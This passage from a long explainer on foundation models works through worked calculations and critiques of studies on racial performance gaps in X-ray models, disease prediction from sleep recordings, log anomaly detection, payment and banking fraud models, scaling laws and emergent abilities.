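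Performance still differed between racial groups. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst of four groups averaged 0.069. In the six models tested, removing race barely changed the gap, from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) widened it to 0.079. Some of the gap may be noise from the smaller groups, because no group did consistently badly and the four groups' mean AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

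These results weaken one explanation for CheXzero's errors. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that, on 666 X-rays, it missed disease more unevenly across sex, age and race than radiologists did, and suggested that the demographic information it encodes could be why. Kim and colleagues ran their test on the same model. Removing race lowered its AUROC by only 0.0013, although its AUROC still differed between racial groups by 0.059. The two studies obtained diagnoses from the model in different ways, and CheXzero had been trained on images from the Boston collection, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

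The procedure removed only the information about race that a simple linear classifier can use. A more flexible probe, which could follow curved relationships, still recovered race from the altered representations with an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers erased five of the attributes with a method that also removes some curved relationships, sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth that of heart failure, but not zero.

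The models in this experiment were frozen, but developers commonly fine-tune a foundation model, adjusting its internal numbers for a particular task. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one model, its representation collapsed into far fewer independent dimensions. They leave open whether a fine-tuned model would depend on race more or less than a frozen one.

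## Sleep recordings that predict later disease

Extra information in medical data can create privacy problems, but it can also have medical uses. Doctors order overnight sleep studies to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops. Researchers have begun using the same recordings to predict other diseases years before diagnosis.

In a sleep study, or polysomnogram, a patient spends a night wearing sensors that record brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity, the heart's electrical signal, airflow, chest movements and blood oxygen. At 128 readings a second, one sensor produces about 3.7 million numbers in eight hours. A technologist then marks the stages of sleep and each time breathing stops or becomes shallow.

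Doctors take a few summary figures from these recordings, such as total sleep time and the share of the night spent in each stage. The main one is the apnea–hypopnea index, the number of breathing interruptions per hour of sleep. A patient with 96 interruptions in six hours of sleep has an index of 16. An index below 5 is normal, 5 to 15 is mild apnea, 15 to 30 is moderate, and 30 or more is severe. In *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, Bilal, Araujo and colleagues (2026) argue that this index captures only a small part of what happens during sleep and is of limited use for predicting later health.

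### A normal heart trace that predicted atrial fibrillation

An earlier result made the idea plausible. Atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke, can come and go, and between episodes a ten-second heart trace looks normal to a cardiologist. In 2019 Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on normal-looking traces from about 181,000 patients, using other traces from the same patients to label who had fibrillation. The network identified held-out patients with fibrillation from a single normal-looking trace with an AUROC of 0.87.

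In a 2022 trial, Noseworthy and colleagues used the network to sort about 1,000 people with no known fibrillation into high-risk and low-risk groups, then had them wear heart monitors for up to 30 days. The monitors detected fibrillation in 7.6% of the high-risk group and 1.6% of the low-risk group. The trial was not randomised and did not test whether finding fibrillation earlier prevents strokes.

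### How SleepFM learns from unlabelled nights

The Mayo network had one target and one kind of signal. SleepFM, which Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) describe in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, uses every signal in the sleep study and predicts more than a thousand diagnoses. The researchers trained and tested it on about 585,000 hours of recordings from some 65,000 people. The first stage of training works as follows:

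1. Cut each signal into five-second segments, and convert each segment into a list of 128 numbers.
2. Combine the sensors into four types: brain and eyes, heart, muscles, and breathing. This step accepts any number of sensors, because clinics use different sets.
3. Combine the segments into one list of 128 numbers for each signal type in each five-minute stretch.
4. Take one signal type, such as the heart, and average the lists for the other three. Train the network to pick out the average that comes from the same five minutes, among those from other stretches.

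This is contrastive training, a form of self-supervised learning. Its loss, which training tries to make small, is:

loss = −ln [exp(s₁) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))]

Here s₁ is the similarity between the heart's list and the correct average, and the other terms are the list's similarities to the wrong averages, all divided by a constant. Suppose three candidates have similarities of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The fraction is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the correct candidate's similarity to 4, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

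To match the signals well, the network has to find what they have in common. A brief awakening, for instance, can change the brain waves, pulse and muscle tension at once. Electrical interference that reaches every sensor would also help the network match signals, so good matching doesn't prove that the features describe the body. This stage used 432,000 hours of recordings and took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. It needed no labels except the signal types.

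### Where the disease labels came from

The second stage did use disease labels. Thapa and colleagues linked the Stanford sleep clinic's recordings to the patients' health records, which covered up to 25 years after the sleep recording, according to Stanford Bio-X's *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep*. They translated the billing codes into a standard list of 1,868 disease categories, left out the rarest, and kept 1,041.

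They then froze the first network and trained a much smaller one on its output. The small network reduces a whole night's recording to 128 numbers, adds the patient's age and sex, and produces a risk score for each of the 1,041 categories. It is trained to give patients who receive a diagnosis higher scores than those still free of it at that time.

People chose every disease that SleepFM predicts, and the network learned only the features. Sebastian Buschjäger, a machine learning researcher in Dortmund who did not work on SleepFM, told DW in *How AI can detect health risks* (2026) that a model can in principle learn a very large number of predictions if the data exist. The list of 1,041 diseases reflects what Stanford's records contained and is weak evidence of which diseases sleep recordings predict especially well.

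A diagnosis counted as a future disease if it first appeared in the record more than seven days after the sleep study. A heart condition that a doctor records two weeks later was probably present on the night of the recording, so the model may have detected it rather than predicted it. The diagnoses also include developmental delays, which begin in childhood, so predicting one means predicting when a doctor will first record it.

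### The C-index, with four patients

Patients develop diseases at different times, and some leave the study before anyone knows whether they will. The concordance index, or C-index, allows for both. It considers pairs of patients and asks whether the one who received the diagnosis first had the higher risk score:

C-index = (comparable pairs ranked correctly) ÷ (all comparable pairs)

A pair is comparable only if the records show who received the diagnosis first. Here are four invented patients:

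| Patient | What happened | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Diagnosed after 2 years | 0.9 |
| B | Diagnosed after 5 years | 0.4 |
| C | Moved away, healthy, after 3 years | 0.6 |
| D | Still healthy after 8 years | 0.5 |

A received the diagnosis while B, C and D were still healthy, so A forms a comparable pair with each of them, and the model ranked all three pairs correctly. B and D are also comparable, but the model ranked them incorrectly because it gave B the lower score. B and C are not comparable, because C might have become ill in year 4. C and D are not comparable either, because neither ever received the diagnosis. The model therefore ranked three of four comparable pairs correctly, which gives a C-index of 0.75. The C-index is interpreted on the same scale as the AUROC.

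A C-index of 0.8 means that, in 80% of comparable pairs of patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who develops the disease first. In HealthDay's *Sleep lab data can predict illnesses years earlier, study finds*, SleepFM co-senior author James Zou described this as the prediction agreeing with what happened 80% of the time, but the figure doesn't measure how often predictions for individual patients are correct. For example, SleepFM's C-index for Parkinson's disease is 0.89, and its AUROC for a diagnosis within six years is 0.93. In a test group of 5,019 patients, 67 (about 1.3%) developed the disease. A model with that AUROC might flag 90% of them, along with 20% of everyone else. It would then flag 60 people who get Parkinson's and about 990 who don't, so only 6% of its flags would be correct.

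### 130 conditions out of 1,041

SleepFM scored at least 0.75 on both the C-index and the AUROC for 130 of the 1,041 categories when tested on Stanford patients excluded from training. The C-index was 0.84 for death, 0.85 for dementia and 0.78 for stroke.

Some of the 130 categories overlap. The more detailed list in an earlier version of the study, *A Multimodal Sleep Foundation Model Developed with 500K Hours of Sleep Recordings* (Thapa, Kjær and colleagues, 2025), includes both "breast cancer" and "malignant neoplasm of female breast", and both "osteoporosis" and "osteoporosis NOS" (not otherwise specified). About seven in eight of all the categories tested did not reach the threshold.

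### What age and sex can do

Prostate and breast cancer have some of the highest scores on the list, with C-indices of 0.89 and 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.90 for each. Thapa and colleagues called the cancer results particularly noteworthy and cited earlier research linking sleep to cancer. News reports repeated the figures.

But hardly any men get breast cancer, and no women get prostate cancer. About 40% of the Stanford test patients were women. Consider a model that knows only a patient's sex and gives women the higher score for breast cancer. It ranks a woman who gets the disease above every man, which is 60% of the comparisons, and ties with the other women, which counts as half of the remaining 40%:

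AUROC from sex alone = 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 2 = 0.80

The same calculation for prostate cancer gives 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 2, or 0.70. To reach 0.90 for both cancers, a model using age would have to rank the woman who gets breast cancer above another woman 75% of the time, and the man who gets prostate cancer above another man 83% of the time. Both rates are plausible in a clinic whose patients ranged in age from 2 to 96. A model could therefore match SleepFM's scores for these cancers without any sleep recording.

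This is why studies like this one need a demographic baseline, a model that has only basic facts about the patient. Thapa and colleagues built one from age, sex, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They did not report a figure for age and sex alone. They also trained a network of SleepFM's design directly on the recordings and the disease labels, skipping the matching stage. These are the average six-year AUROCs for some groups of diseases:

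| Disease group | Demographic baseline | No matching stage, with age and sex | SleepFM without age and sex | SleepFM with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mental disorders | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Respiratory | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Cancers and other growths | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

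For cancers and other growths, the recordings alone did no better than the baseline, and the full model added 0.03. The earlier paper's list of conditions where SleepFM beat the baseline by 0.05 or more also doesn't include breast or prostate cancer. The researchers accept that age predicts cancer well and that the gains for cancer were modest.

The gains for neurological disease are much larger and are better evidence that the recordings contain useful information. For death, the baseline, which used only basic facts about the patient, had a C-index of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for SleepFM. The baseline therefore achieved about 85% of SleepFM's improvement over guessing.

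The second column shows that a network given the full recordings, age and sex did surprisingly little better than predictions based on four facts from a patient's file. The disease labels were apparently too few or too noisy for the network to learn useful features from them alone. Training it first to match signals, without any disease labels, improved the predictions.

### A baseline that may be too weak

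A gain over the baseline shows that sleep adds information only if the baseline makes good use of age and sex, and some of the individual results suggest that it did not. The baseline's C-index was 0.71 for male infertility and 0.80 for female infertility. Sex alone would give about 0.70 and 0.80 in this group of patients, so the baseline seems to have got almost nothing from age. Age should have helped, because doctors rarely diagnose infertility in children or pensioners.

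SleepFM scored 0.82 and 0.89 for the same two diagnoses. These higher scores more likely reflect better use of age than a link between sleep and fertility. The baseline also had a C-index of only 0.58 for developmental delays and 0.44 for childhood failure to thrive. Simply assigning higher risk to younger patients should do much better than that, though the second figure is very uncertain because there were few cases.

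Leaving age and sex out of SleepFM's inputs does not rule out that its predictions depend on them, because the recordings contain information about both. When Thapa and colleagues trained small networks to predict age and sex from SleepFM's frozen output, the age estimates were off by 7.3 years on average, and the AUROC for sex was 0.86. A fairer test would compare SleepFM with a well-tuned model that uses only age and sex, or compare patients of the same sex and similar age with one another.

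### Later patients and another cohort

All the training data came from before 2020, so the researchers could test SleepFM on Stanford patients who had their sleep study later. The earlier version of the paper gives the C-index for both groups:

| Outcome | Original test patients | Patients from 2020 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
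| Stroke | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Respiratory failure | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Predictions of death, dementia and heart failure remained accurate for the later patients, but predictions of stroke and respiratory failure did not. The published paper highlights the first three results. The later patients had at most four years of follow-up, so there were fewer cases to count. Covid-19 may also have changed who developed respiratory failure after 2020.

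The second test used the Sleep Heart Health Study, which recruited 6,441 American adults aged 40 and over in the 1990s. The researchers had not used these recordings in SleepFM's matching stage. They retrained the small network on 3,291 of the participants and then tested it on 2,000 others. The C-index was 0.81 for stroke, 0.83 for heart failure and 0.86 for death from cardiovascular disease. Only six outcomes were available, all cardiovascular, and SleepFM predicted five of them more accurately than the demographic baseline. Because the small network was retrained, the result shows that SleepFM's features are useful in another population, but not that a hospital could install the Stanford model and expect the same accuracy.

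### Who spends a night in a sleep clinic

About nine in ten of the recordings in the matching stage, and all of those linked to the 1,041 categories, came from sleep clinics. People usually go there because a doctor has referred them. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that people without sleep complaints, and those who can't easily get to a clinic, are underrepresented.

A referral for a sleep study can itself be evidence of disease. Parkinson's disease often follows REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams, so a neurologist who suspects early Parkinson's has good reason to order a sleep study. As with the hospital blood tests, some of the patients whose recordings showed signs of disease were tested because a doctor was already worried. The signs are real, but a model may find far fewer of them among people who never saw a neurologist.

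A wide range of ages also raises the C-index for diseases of old age. In a clinic that treats both toddlers and people in their nineties, many pairs of patients are easy to rank by risk. In a group of 60-year-olds, the same model would have a lower C-index for dementia even if it worked just as well for each person.

### What the signal types and sleep stages explain

To find out which parts of the recording matter, the researchers trained separate models on each type of signal. The earlier paper gives these C-indices:

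| Outcome | Brain and eyes | Heart | Breathing | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Dementia | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Brain signals predict dementia best, and heart signals are among the best predictors of atrial fibrillation, which makes medical sense. But the differences between signal types are small, so each type evidently carries much of the same information, some of which may reflect the person's age.

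The categories also overlap. The "breathing" group includes pulse readings, so it is not very surprising that it predicts fibrillation as well as the heart trace does. In about 18% of the Stanford recordings, the "muscle" group also contained a pulse sensor channel. These tests therefore can't cleanly separate what breathing signals predict from what heart signals predict.

Models trained on a single stage of sleep predicted death with a C-index of 0.77 for light sleep, 0.76 for REM sleep and 0.72 for deep sleep. A model trained only on the parts of the recordings when the patient was awake also scored 0.77. Much of what predicts death in these recordings may therefore have little to do with sleep, and a night of monitoring may simply be a long and thorough measurement of the body. All four scores are below the demographic baseline of 0.79. The deep sleep model may have scored lowest only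 because the recordings contain less deep sleep to learn from.

None of these tests identifies the pattern SleepFM relies on, such as a particular brain wave or a change in the pulse, and Thapa and colleagues say that finding it needs further work. Matthias Jakobs, another computer scientist in Dortmund, told DW that most AI methods do not learn what causes what.

### A second model, with no disease labels

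Bilal and colleagues, at IBM Research and the Cleveland Clinic, took nearly the opposite approach. They trained their network on the sleep stages, breathing interruptions and drops in blood oxygen that technologists had marked in about 9,200 recordings. They then used a program to group patients whose nights the network represented similarly, without using any information about later disease. Five was the largest number of groups that gave a stable division. The researchers looked up what had happened to the patients only after forming the groups, which they then numbered from lowest to highest risk.

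They report hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, people in one group are dying at twice the rate of those in another. These are the ratios for the two highest-risk groups compared with group 1, among 7,043 patients of whom 544 died:

| Adjusted for | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Age, gender and body mass index | 1.84 | 2.73 |
| The above and existing illnesses | 1.67 | 2.16 |
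| The above and the apnea–hypopnea index | 1.75 | 2.38 |

Age, gender and weight explain much of the raw difference, as they did for SleepFM, but the remaining gap is substantial. This adjustment deals with age more directly than a comparison with a separate baseline model does. Nobody chose death as a target when forming the groups, so the result is closer to an undesigned prediction than SleepFM's are. However, people still chose the training labels and which outcomes to look up.

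The standard apnea categories showed no significant link with death in the same patients, but that comparison slightly overstates the new model's advantage. When Bilal and colleagues applied the model without retraining to the Sleep Heart Health Study, the hazard ratio for death in group 5 was 1.58. An older analysis of that study had found a ratio of 1.46 for severe apnea. The two ratios are close, though they use different reference groups.

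The Cleveland study also comes closer to identifying a cue. When the researchers divided the patients into only two groups, the high-risk one largely overlapped with group 5. They could predict a patient's group with over 90% accuracy from a single measure of how often sleep stages changed within ten minutes. If the high-risk group is small, some of that accuracy is due to its size, because guessing "low risk" for everyone would also be right most of the time. Still, doctors can look for broken sleep. But no combination of standard measures reliably reproduced the five groups.

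Setting the brain or heart signals to zero moved many patients in groups 1 to 3 into different groups, so the sorting does not depend on breathing alone. But the training data included nothing like a sleeping patient with no brain waves, and some patients may have changed groups only because the input was impossible. The test also did not measure how well the new groups predicted death, so it does not show whether the brain and heart signals improve that prediction.

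## Payment and event logs used to train general prediction models

SleepFM learned first from unlabelled recordings and then from diagnoses. Payment and software companies now do much the same with their own logs. They train one large model to fill in or continue the record, then adapt it to predict fraud, unpaid loans or anything else they have labels for. The approach began with the narrower aim of detecting unusual behaviour in computer systems.

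### Learning the usual order of log entries

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a computer log as a language with a very small vocabulary. Programs print messages from fixed templates, such as "Took * seconds to build instance", and each template counts as one word. A neural network reads the last ten templates and estimates the probability of each template coming next. If the next entry's template is not among the nine most likely, DeepLog raises an alert. It trains only on logs from normal operation, so it needs no examples of failures or attacks.

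The main test used 11.2 million log entries from Hadoop, a system that spreads data processing over many machines. Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1% of the total. On the rest, it missed 619 of 15,200 abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged 833 of 553,366 normal ones.

An N-gram model, a far simpler method that counts how often each entry has followed the entries before it, did nearly as well. Using only the previous entry, it missed 739 abnormal sessions and raised 1,360 false alarms. *Pinpointing Anomaly Events in Logs from Stability Testing* (Mäntylä and Varela, 2022) compared an N-gram model with a network of the same type as DeepLog's. On Hadoop logs, the N-gram model predicted the next entry correctly 90.4% of the time and the network 90.0%. The network was slightly better on longer logs from Android phones.

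The order a model learns from a log also goes out of date. In the log of a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, many message templates appeared only during particular periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, DeepLog had a false alarm rate of 40.1%. The rate fell to 1.7% when the network updated itself after each false alarm, but this requires someone to check the alerts and report every mistake.

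### Five charges on one card

DeepLog's network learns by making this loss as small as possible:

loss = −(1/n) · [ln p(e₁) + ln p(e₂ | e₁) + … + ln p(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)]

Here e₁ to eₙ are the events in the log, and each p is the probability the model gave to the event that came next. DeepLog bases each probability on only the previous ten entries rather than on all earlier entries. A model that gave each of these events a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

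This loss can reward a model for keeping track of something that the log does not record. Suppose that thieves hold one payment card in 100, and that thieves and owners spend differently. All the figures are invented:

| Next charge | Owner has the card | Thief has the card |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tiny online charge | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Gift card | 0.02 | 0.30 |

One card's log has five events: four tiny charges and then a gift card. Before the first event, the best estimate for a tiny charge is 0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.085. Once it has happened, the chance that a thief has the card is 0.01 × 0.60 ÷ 0.085, or 7%, and every later charge raises it again:

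| Event | Chance of theft beforehand | Probability, using the history | Probability, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny charge | 1% | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Tiny charge | 7% | 0.117 | 0.085 |
| Tiny charge | 36% | 0.268 | 0.085 |
| Tiny charge | 81% | 0.501 | 0.085 |
| Gift card | 97% | 0.292 | 0.023 |

The loss is 1.57 for the model that uses the history and 2.73 for the one that ignores it. Training therefore favours the first model, even though nothing in the log labels the card as stolen.

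The model could learn that tiny charges tend to follow tiny charges without having an internal number that stands for theft. If it predicted as well as a model that had such a number, its loss would be just as low. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that anyone could read theft from the model's representation.

Du and colleagues describe a similar case in a computer log whose entries don't include the name of the task. Two tasks print entries 54 and 57, but then one prints 18 and the other 56. Given only the two shared entries, a network assigns a probability of 80% to 18 and 20% to 56. If it is also given the entry before them, it predicts the next one with certainty, because that earlier entry differs between the tasks.

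Real payment data contain many such possible clues. If a customer who has long used one card and one phone pays from a new device, somebody may have taken over the account. *ID2Pattern* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payment company Ant International, replaced each card and device number with its order of first appearance in the customer's history. A model can then learn what a new device means, but it cannot memorise particular devices the way some intrusion detectors apparently memorised the attacker's address. Zhao and colleagues report that the method works equally well when every card and device number is new to the model.

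### Stripe's payment model

In 2025 Stripe, which handles online payments for businesses, announced a foundation model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Emily Sands, the company's head of data and AI, described how it works in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The model turns each payment, or a short sequence of payments, into an embedding. Its inputs include card details, the type of merchant, the internet address, and activity involving the same card, device or merchant in the last few minutes.

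Stripe trained the first version to fill in hidden parts of the records rather than predict the next payment, then trained it further to place similar payments close together. The hidden-cause argument applies here too, because a model can often fill in a missing field better if it can infer who is using the card.

Stripe first applied the model to card testing, in which criminals make tiny charges to see which stolen card numbers still work. They hide these charges in the traffic of large merchants. A single charge of 50 cents looks harmless, so the detector examines sequences of embeddings. Sands gives the example of 200 nearly identical requests that arrive about 40 seconds apart through changing internet addresses. Their embeddings form a separate cluster, which a small classifier can block within milliseconds.

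According to Sands, detection of card testing at large merchants rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe announced the same change as a 64% improvement, because the increase of 38 percentage points is 64% of the original rate. The share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%, a relative reduction of about 93%.

But Stripe's announcement gives no false positive rate. Suppose a large retailer has 300,000 genuine charges and 300 test charges, and the detector catches 291 of the tests. If it also blocks 0.1% of the genuine charges, about half of the charges it blocks are genuine. If it blocks 1% of them, more than nine in ten are. The fintech publication WhiteSight writes that wrongly declined payments did not increase, but gives no number. Stripe says that a later product, which customises models for individual businesses, detects at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives.

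The announcement also does not explain how Stripe counted the attacks it missed, which matters because the new model helped find them. Before using the new model to block payments, Stripe had it label suspected card testing, asked human experts to check the labels, and retrained its older model on the result. Sands said the older model then performed much better. Some of the benefit therefore came from better labels, which an older kind of model could also use. Sands did not say whether the 59% dates from before or after that retraining.

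Stripe has since begun using the model for other tasks, such as predicting abusive sign-ups. Some of these tasks have no reliable labels, because a customer who abuses a free trial may never make a payment that anyone disputes. Stripe uses a language model to judge whether the payment model's explanation of each suspicious case is plausible. This can catch careless labels, but it is a much weaker check than a bank's confirmation that someone stole the card.

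### Revolut's general model for banking

The bank Revolut has published far more about its model. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 24 billion events from 26 million customers in 111 countries. The events include payments, trades, messages from the bank and taps in its app. The researchers hid single values, whole events, or every value of one kind, such as all the amounts, and the model learned to restore them.

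They then adapted the model to six tasks and compared it with the specialised models that Revolut already had. They published only relative changes, because the actual scores are commercially sensitive. PR-AUC in this table is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which suits rare outcomes such as default:

| Task and measure | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
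| Default on credit, PR-AUC | +70.3% | +98.0% | +130.2% |
| Default on credit, AUROC | +6.2% | +10.1% | +12.4% |
| Fraud, precision | +0.3% | +12.3% | +16.7% |
| Fraud, recall | +33.4% | +66.4% | +64.7% |
| Products a customer will take up, average precision | +10.6% | +31.5% | +40.5% |
| Opening a message about an unfinished credit application, AUROC | +19.6% | +17.4% | +20.4% |
| Payments that will recur, F1 | +5.2% | +5.8% | +5.6% |
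| Customers who will be profitable, AUROC | −0.8% | +0.9% | +2.6% |

Relative changes are hard to interpret, but they do put upper limits on the older models' performance. Recall can't exceed 100%, so an improvement of 64.7% means that the older fraud model caught at most 61% of fraud at the threshold used. By the same reasoning, the older credit model had an AUROC of at most 0.89 and a PR-AUC of at most 0.43. The largest gains may be partly due to the weakness of the older models.

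Only part of the gains came from general training. Ostroukhov and colleagues also trained the 100-million-parameter network from scratch on each task. For credit default, the version with general training had a PR-AUC 13% higher than the version trained from scratch. Since the version with general training beat the older model by 98%, the one trained from scratch must have beaten it by about 75%. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from the network's design and the data it received, and did not require a foundation model. General training helped more with the unfinished applications, where Revolut had few labelled examples.

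Besides the sequence of events, the model receives a profile of the customer that includes account age, subscription plan and region. Adding this profile to the smallest model raised its recall for fraud by 85.6% compared with a version that used only events. Embeddings built from such data could well contain sensitive attributes that nobody intended to capture, as the face classifier's embeddings did.

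On a seventh task, detecting money laundering, PRAGMA scored 47.1% below Revolut's existing model on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Launderers move money between accounts, and the existing model can use links between customers. PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately, so it cannot detect evidence that appears only in other customers' records. The test put PRAGMA at some disadvantage because the researchers used its embeddings without fine-tuning, which had improved its results on the other tasks.

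### One predictor for 50 unfamiliar logs

PRAGMA works on one bank's records. *Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs* (Spaeh, Jaffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader model from the software company Celonis, the Foundation Event Predictor. The researchers trained it on 696 public datasets from areas such as finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and tested it on 50 others.

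An event numbered 12 may be a purchase order in one log and a blood test in another. The researchers therefore reassigned the model's codes for events in each round of training, so that it could not attach a lasting meaning to any number. For a new log, the predictor receives a set of example sequences and works as follows:

1. Convert the history of the current case into a list of numbers.
2. Do the same for every point in the example sequences, where the next event is already known.
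3. Give each example a weight according to how similar its history is to the current one.
4. Combine the examples' next events, using those weights, to predict what will happen and when.

Suppose three past loan applications are weighted 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 by their similarity to the current one. If the bank's next step was to approve the first and third and reject the second, approval gets a total weight of 0.76. The real model then passes this combination through another small network. Applying the model to a new log doesn't change its parameters.

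Spaeh and colleagues compared it with models trained separately on each of the 50 logs, which they sorted by difficulty:

| Share of next events predicted correctly | Easy logs | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best type of model, trained on each log | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Foundation Event Predictor | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Same design, trained on each log | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| FM-v2, an earlier foundation model | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

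The general model comes close to the best specialised ones without training on the new log, and clearly beats models of the same design that were each trained on a single log. So it has learned something about event sequences that carries over between very different systems. However, the main comparison doesn't include a counting model, and on Hadoop logs counting was enough to match a neural network. The tests also cover only the next event and its timing, so they don't show whether the general model's representation would help with fraud or any other new use.

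### When hand-built features are already good

Before foundation models, fraud analysts wrote their own inputs, such as the number of payments today or whether the recipient is new. *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (Butvinik, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) used several years of real business payments to test whether learned embeddings add anything to these inputs. The researchers work at NICE Actimize, which sells fraud detection software.

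They trained a network without labels to recognise which stretch of later payments belonged to a given history. Then they gave its embeddings to a standard classifier, with and without 30 hand-built features:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 30 hand-built features | 0.9245 |
| 30 features and embeddings | 0.9205 |
| Embeddings alone | 0.8644 |

The embeddings contained useful information, but evidently little that the 30 features lacked. The features already covered new devices and unfamiliar recipients, which are the kind of clues a sequence model might find. The small drop from adding the embeddings was measured on only one split of the data, so it means little.

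This was also a modest test of the idea. Each embedding had only 32 numbers, and the fraud task used windows of three payments although the network had trained on histories of at least 15. When the network received fixed facts about each business during training, it could match histories to later payments by identifying the business, without learning how the business's behaviour changed, so the researchers removed those facts.

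Sands described a similar pattern at Stripe, where adding raw embeddings often did not improve a model that engineers had refined for six years, but sometimes immediately improved newer, less polished models. Revolut's large gains are therefore compatible with the null result at NICE Actimize. Embeddings seem to help most where nobody has yet worked out good features, which also makes them attractive for new uses.

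### What a scaling study can forecast

Developers of language models use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict the loss of larger models before paying to train them. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (Brüel Gabrielsson, 2026) applies this method to models that predict a shopper's next action, such as a search, a click or a purchase. The study used about 600 training runs, and the largest used 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest.

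Some of the results are regular enough for developers to use in planning. The best number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of computation raised to the power 0.617. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 4.1 times as large and train it on about 2.4 times as many events. The best share of parameters for the part that reads each individual event stayed near 2% throughout.

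The best training settings depend on how performance is measured. Models are trained on batches of examples, and beyond a certain batch size, larger batches save few additional training steps. Brüel Gabrielsson found that this size was about 574 when measuring loss, but about 201 when using a score that rewards placing the right product near the top of a list. The training loss also did not always predict how well a model would rank products from the full catalogue. All these measures concern predicting the next action.

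Revolut trained three sizes of PRAGMA on the same data with the same method. Each increase in size improved the prediction of credit default but made almost no difference to recognising recurring payments. A forecast of the training loss would not have shown which task would benefit.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

This problem is sharpest in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. In one example, versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. The paper argues that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

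Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model predicts each event in a log correctly with probability p, and gets credit only if it predicts the next five events correctly. Its score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model has improved steadily, but the score makes an ability seem to appear suddenly.

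They found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, it improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues explained why multiple-choice scores remain hard to forecast. The scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to both the right answer and each wrong one, and these can change differently as models grow. Changing the scoring method therefore explains many sudden jumps, but it has not made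 every ability predictable.

Event models also improve unevenly as training datasets are added. Spaeh and colleagues trained versions of their predictor on 3, 10, 30, 50 and 696 datasets and tested them on 23 unfamiliar logs. Accuracy was 39.1%, 49.5%, 67.5%, 67.6% and 68.7%, respectively. Extrapolating from the first two figures would have underestimated the third, and extrapolating from the first three would have greatly overestimated the last. Each prediction is a single event, so the scoring of long answers can't explain this unevenness. The version trained on 10 datasets also made wildly wrong predictions of timing, so part of the jump between 10 and 30 datasets may reflect unstable training.

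Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict which new uses will work. In the invented card example, a model that takes no account of theft has an average loss of 0.398 over all cards. With perfect information about who held the card, the loss would be 0.380. The difference is less than 5% because only one card in 100 is stolen. Another model might achieve the same reduction by predicting ordinary purchases slightly better, which would put it at the same point on a scaling curve even though it would be useless against thieves.

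Forecasting a model's performance on a particular use requires testing several smaller models on labeled data for that use, so nobody can make a forecast for a use they haven't thought of. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, told The Stack that it "wasn't obvious" that the approach would work on payments at all. Stripe's engineers usually test the embeddings by adding them to an existing model, retraining it, and checking whether it improves.

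## Tracing the signal behind an Alzheimer's blood test

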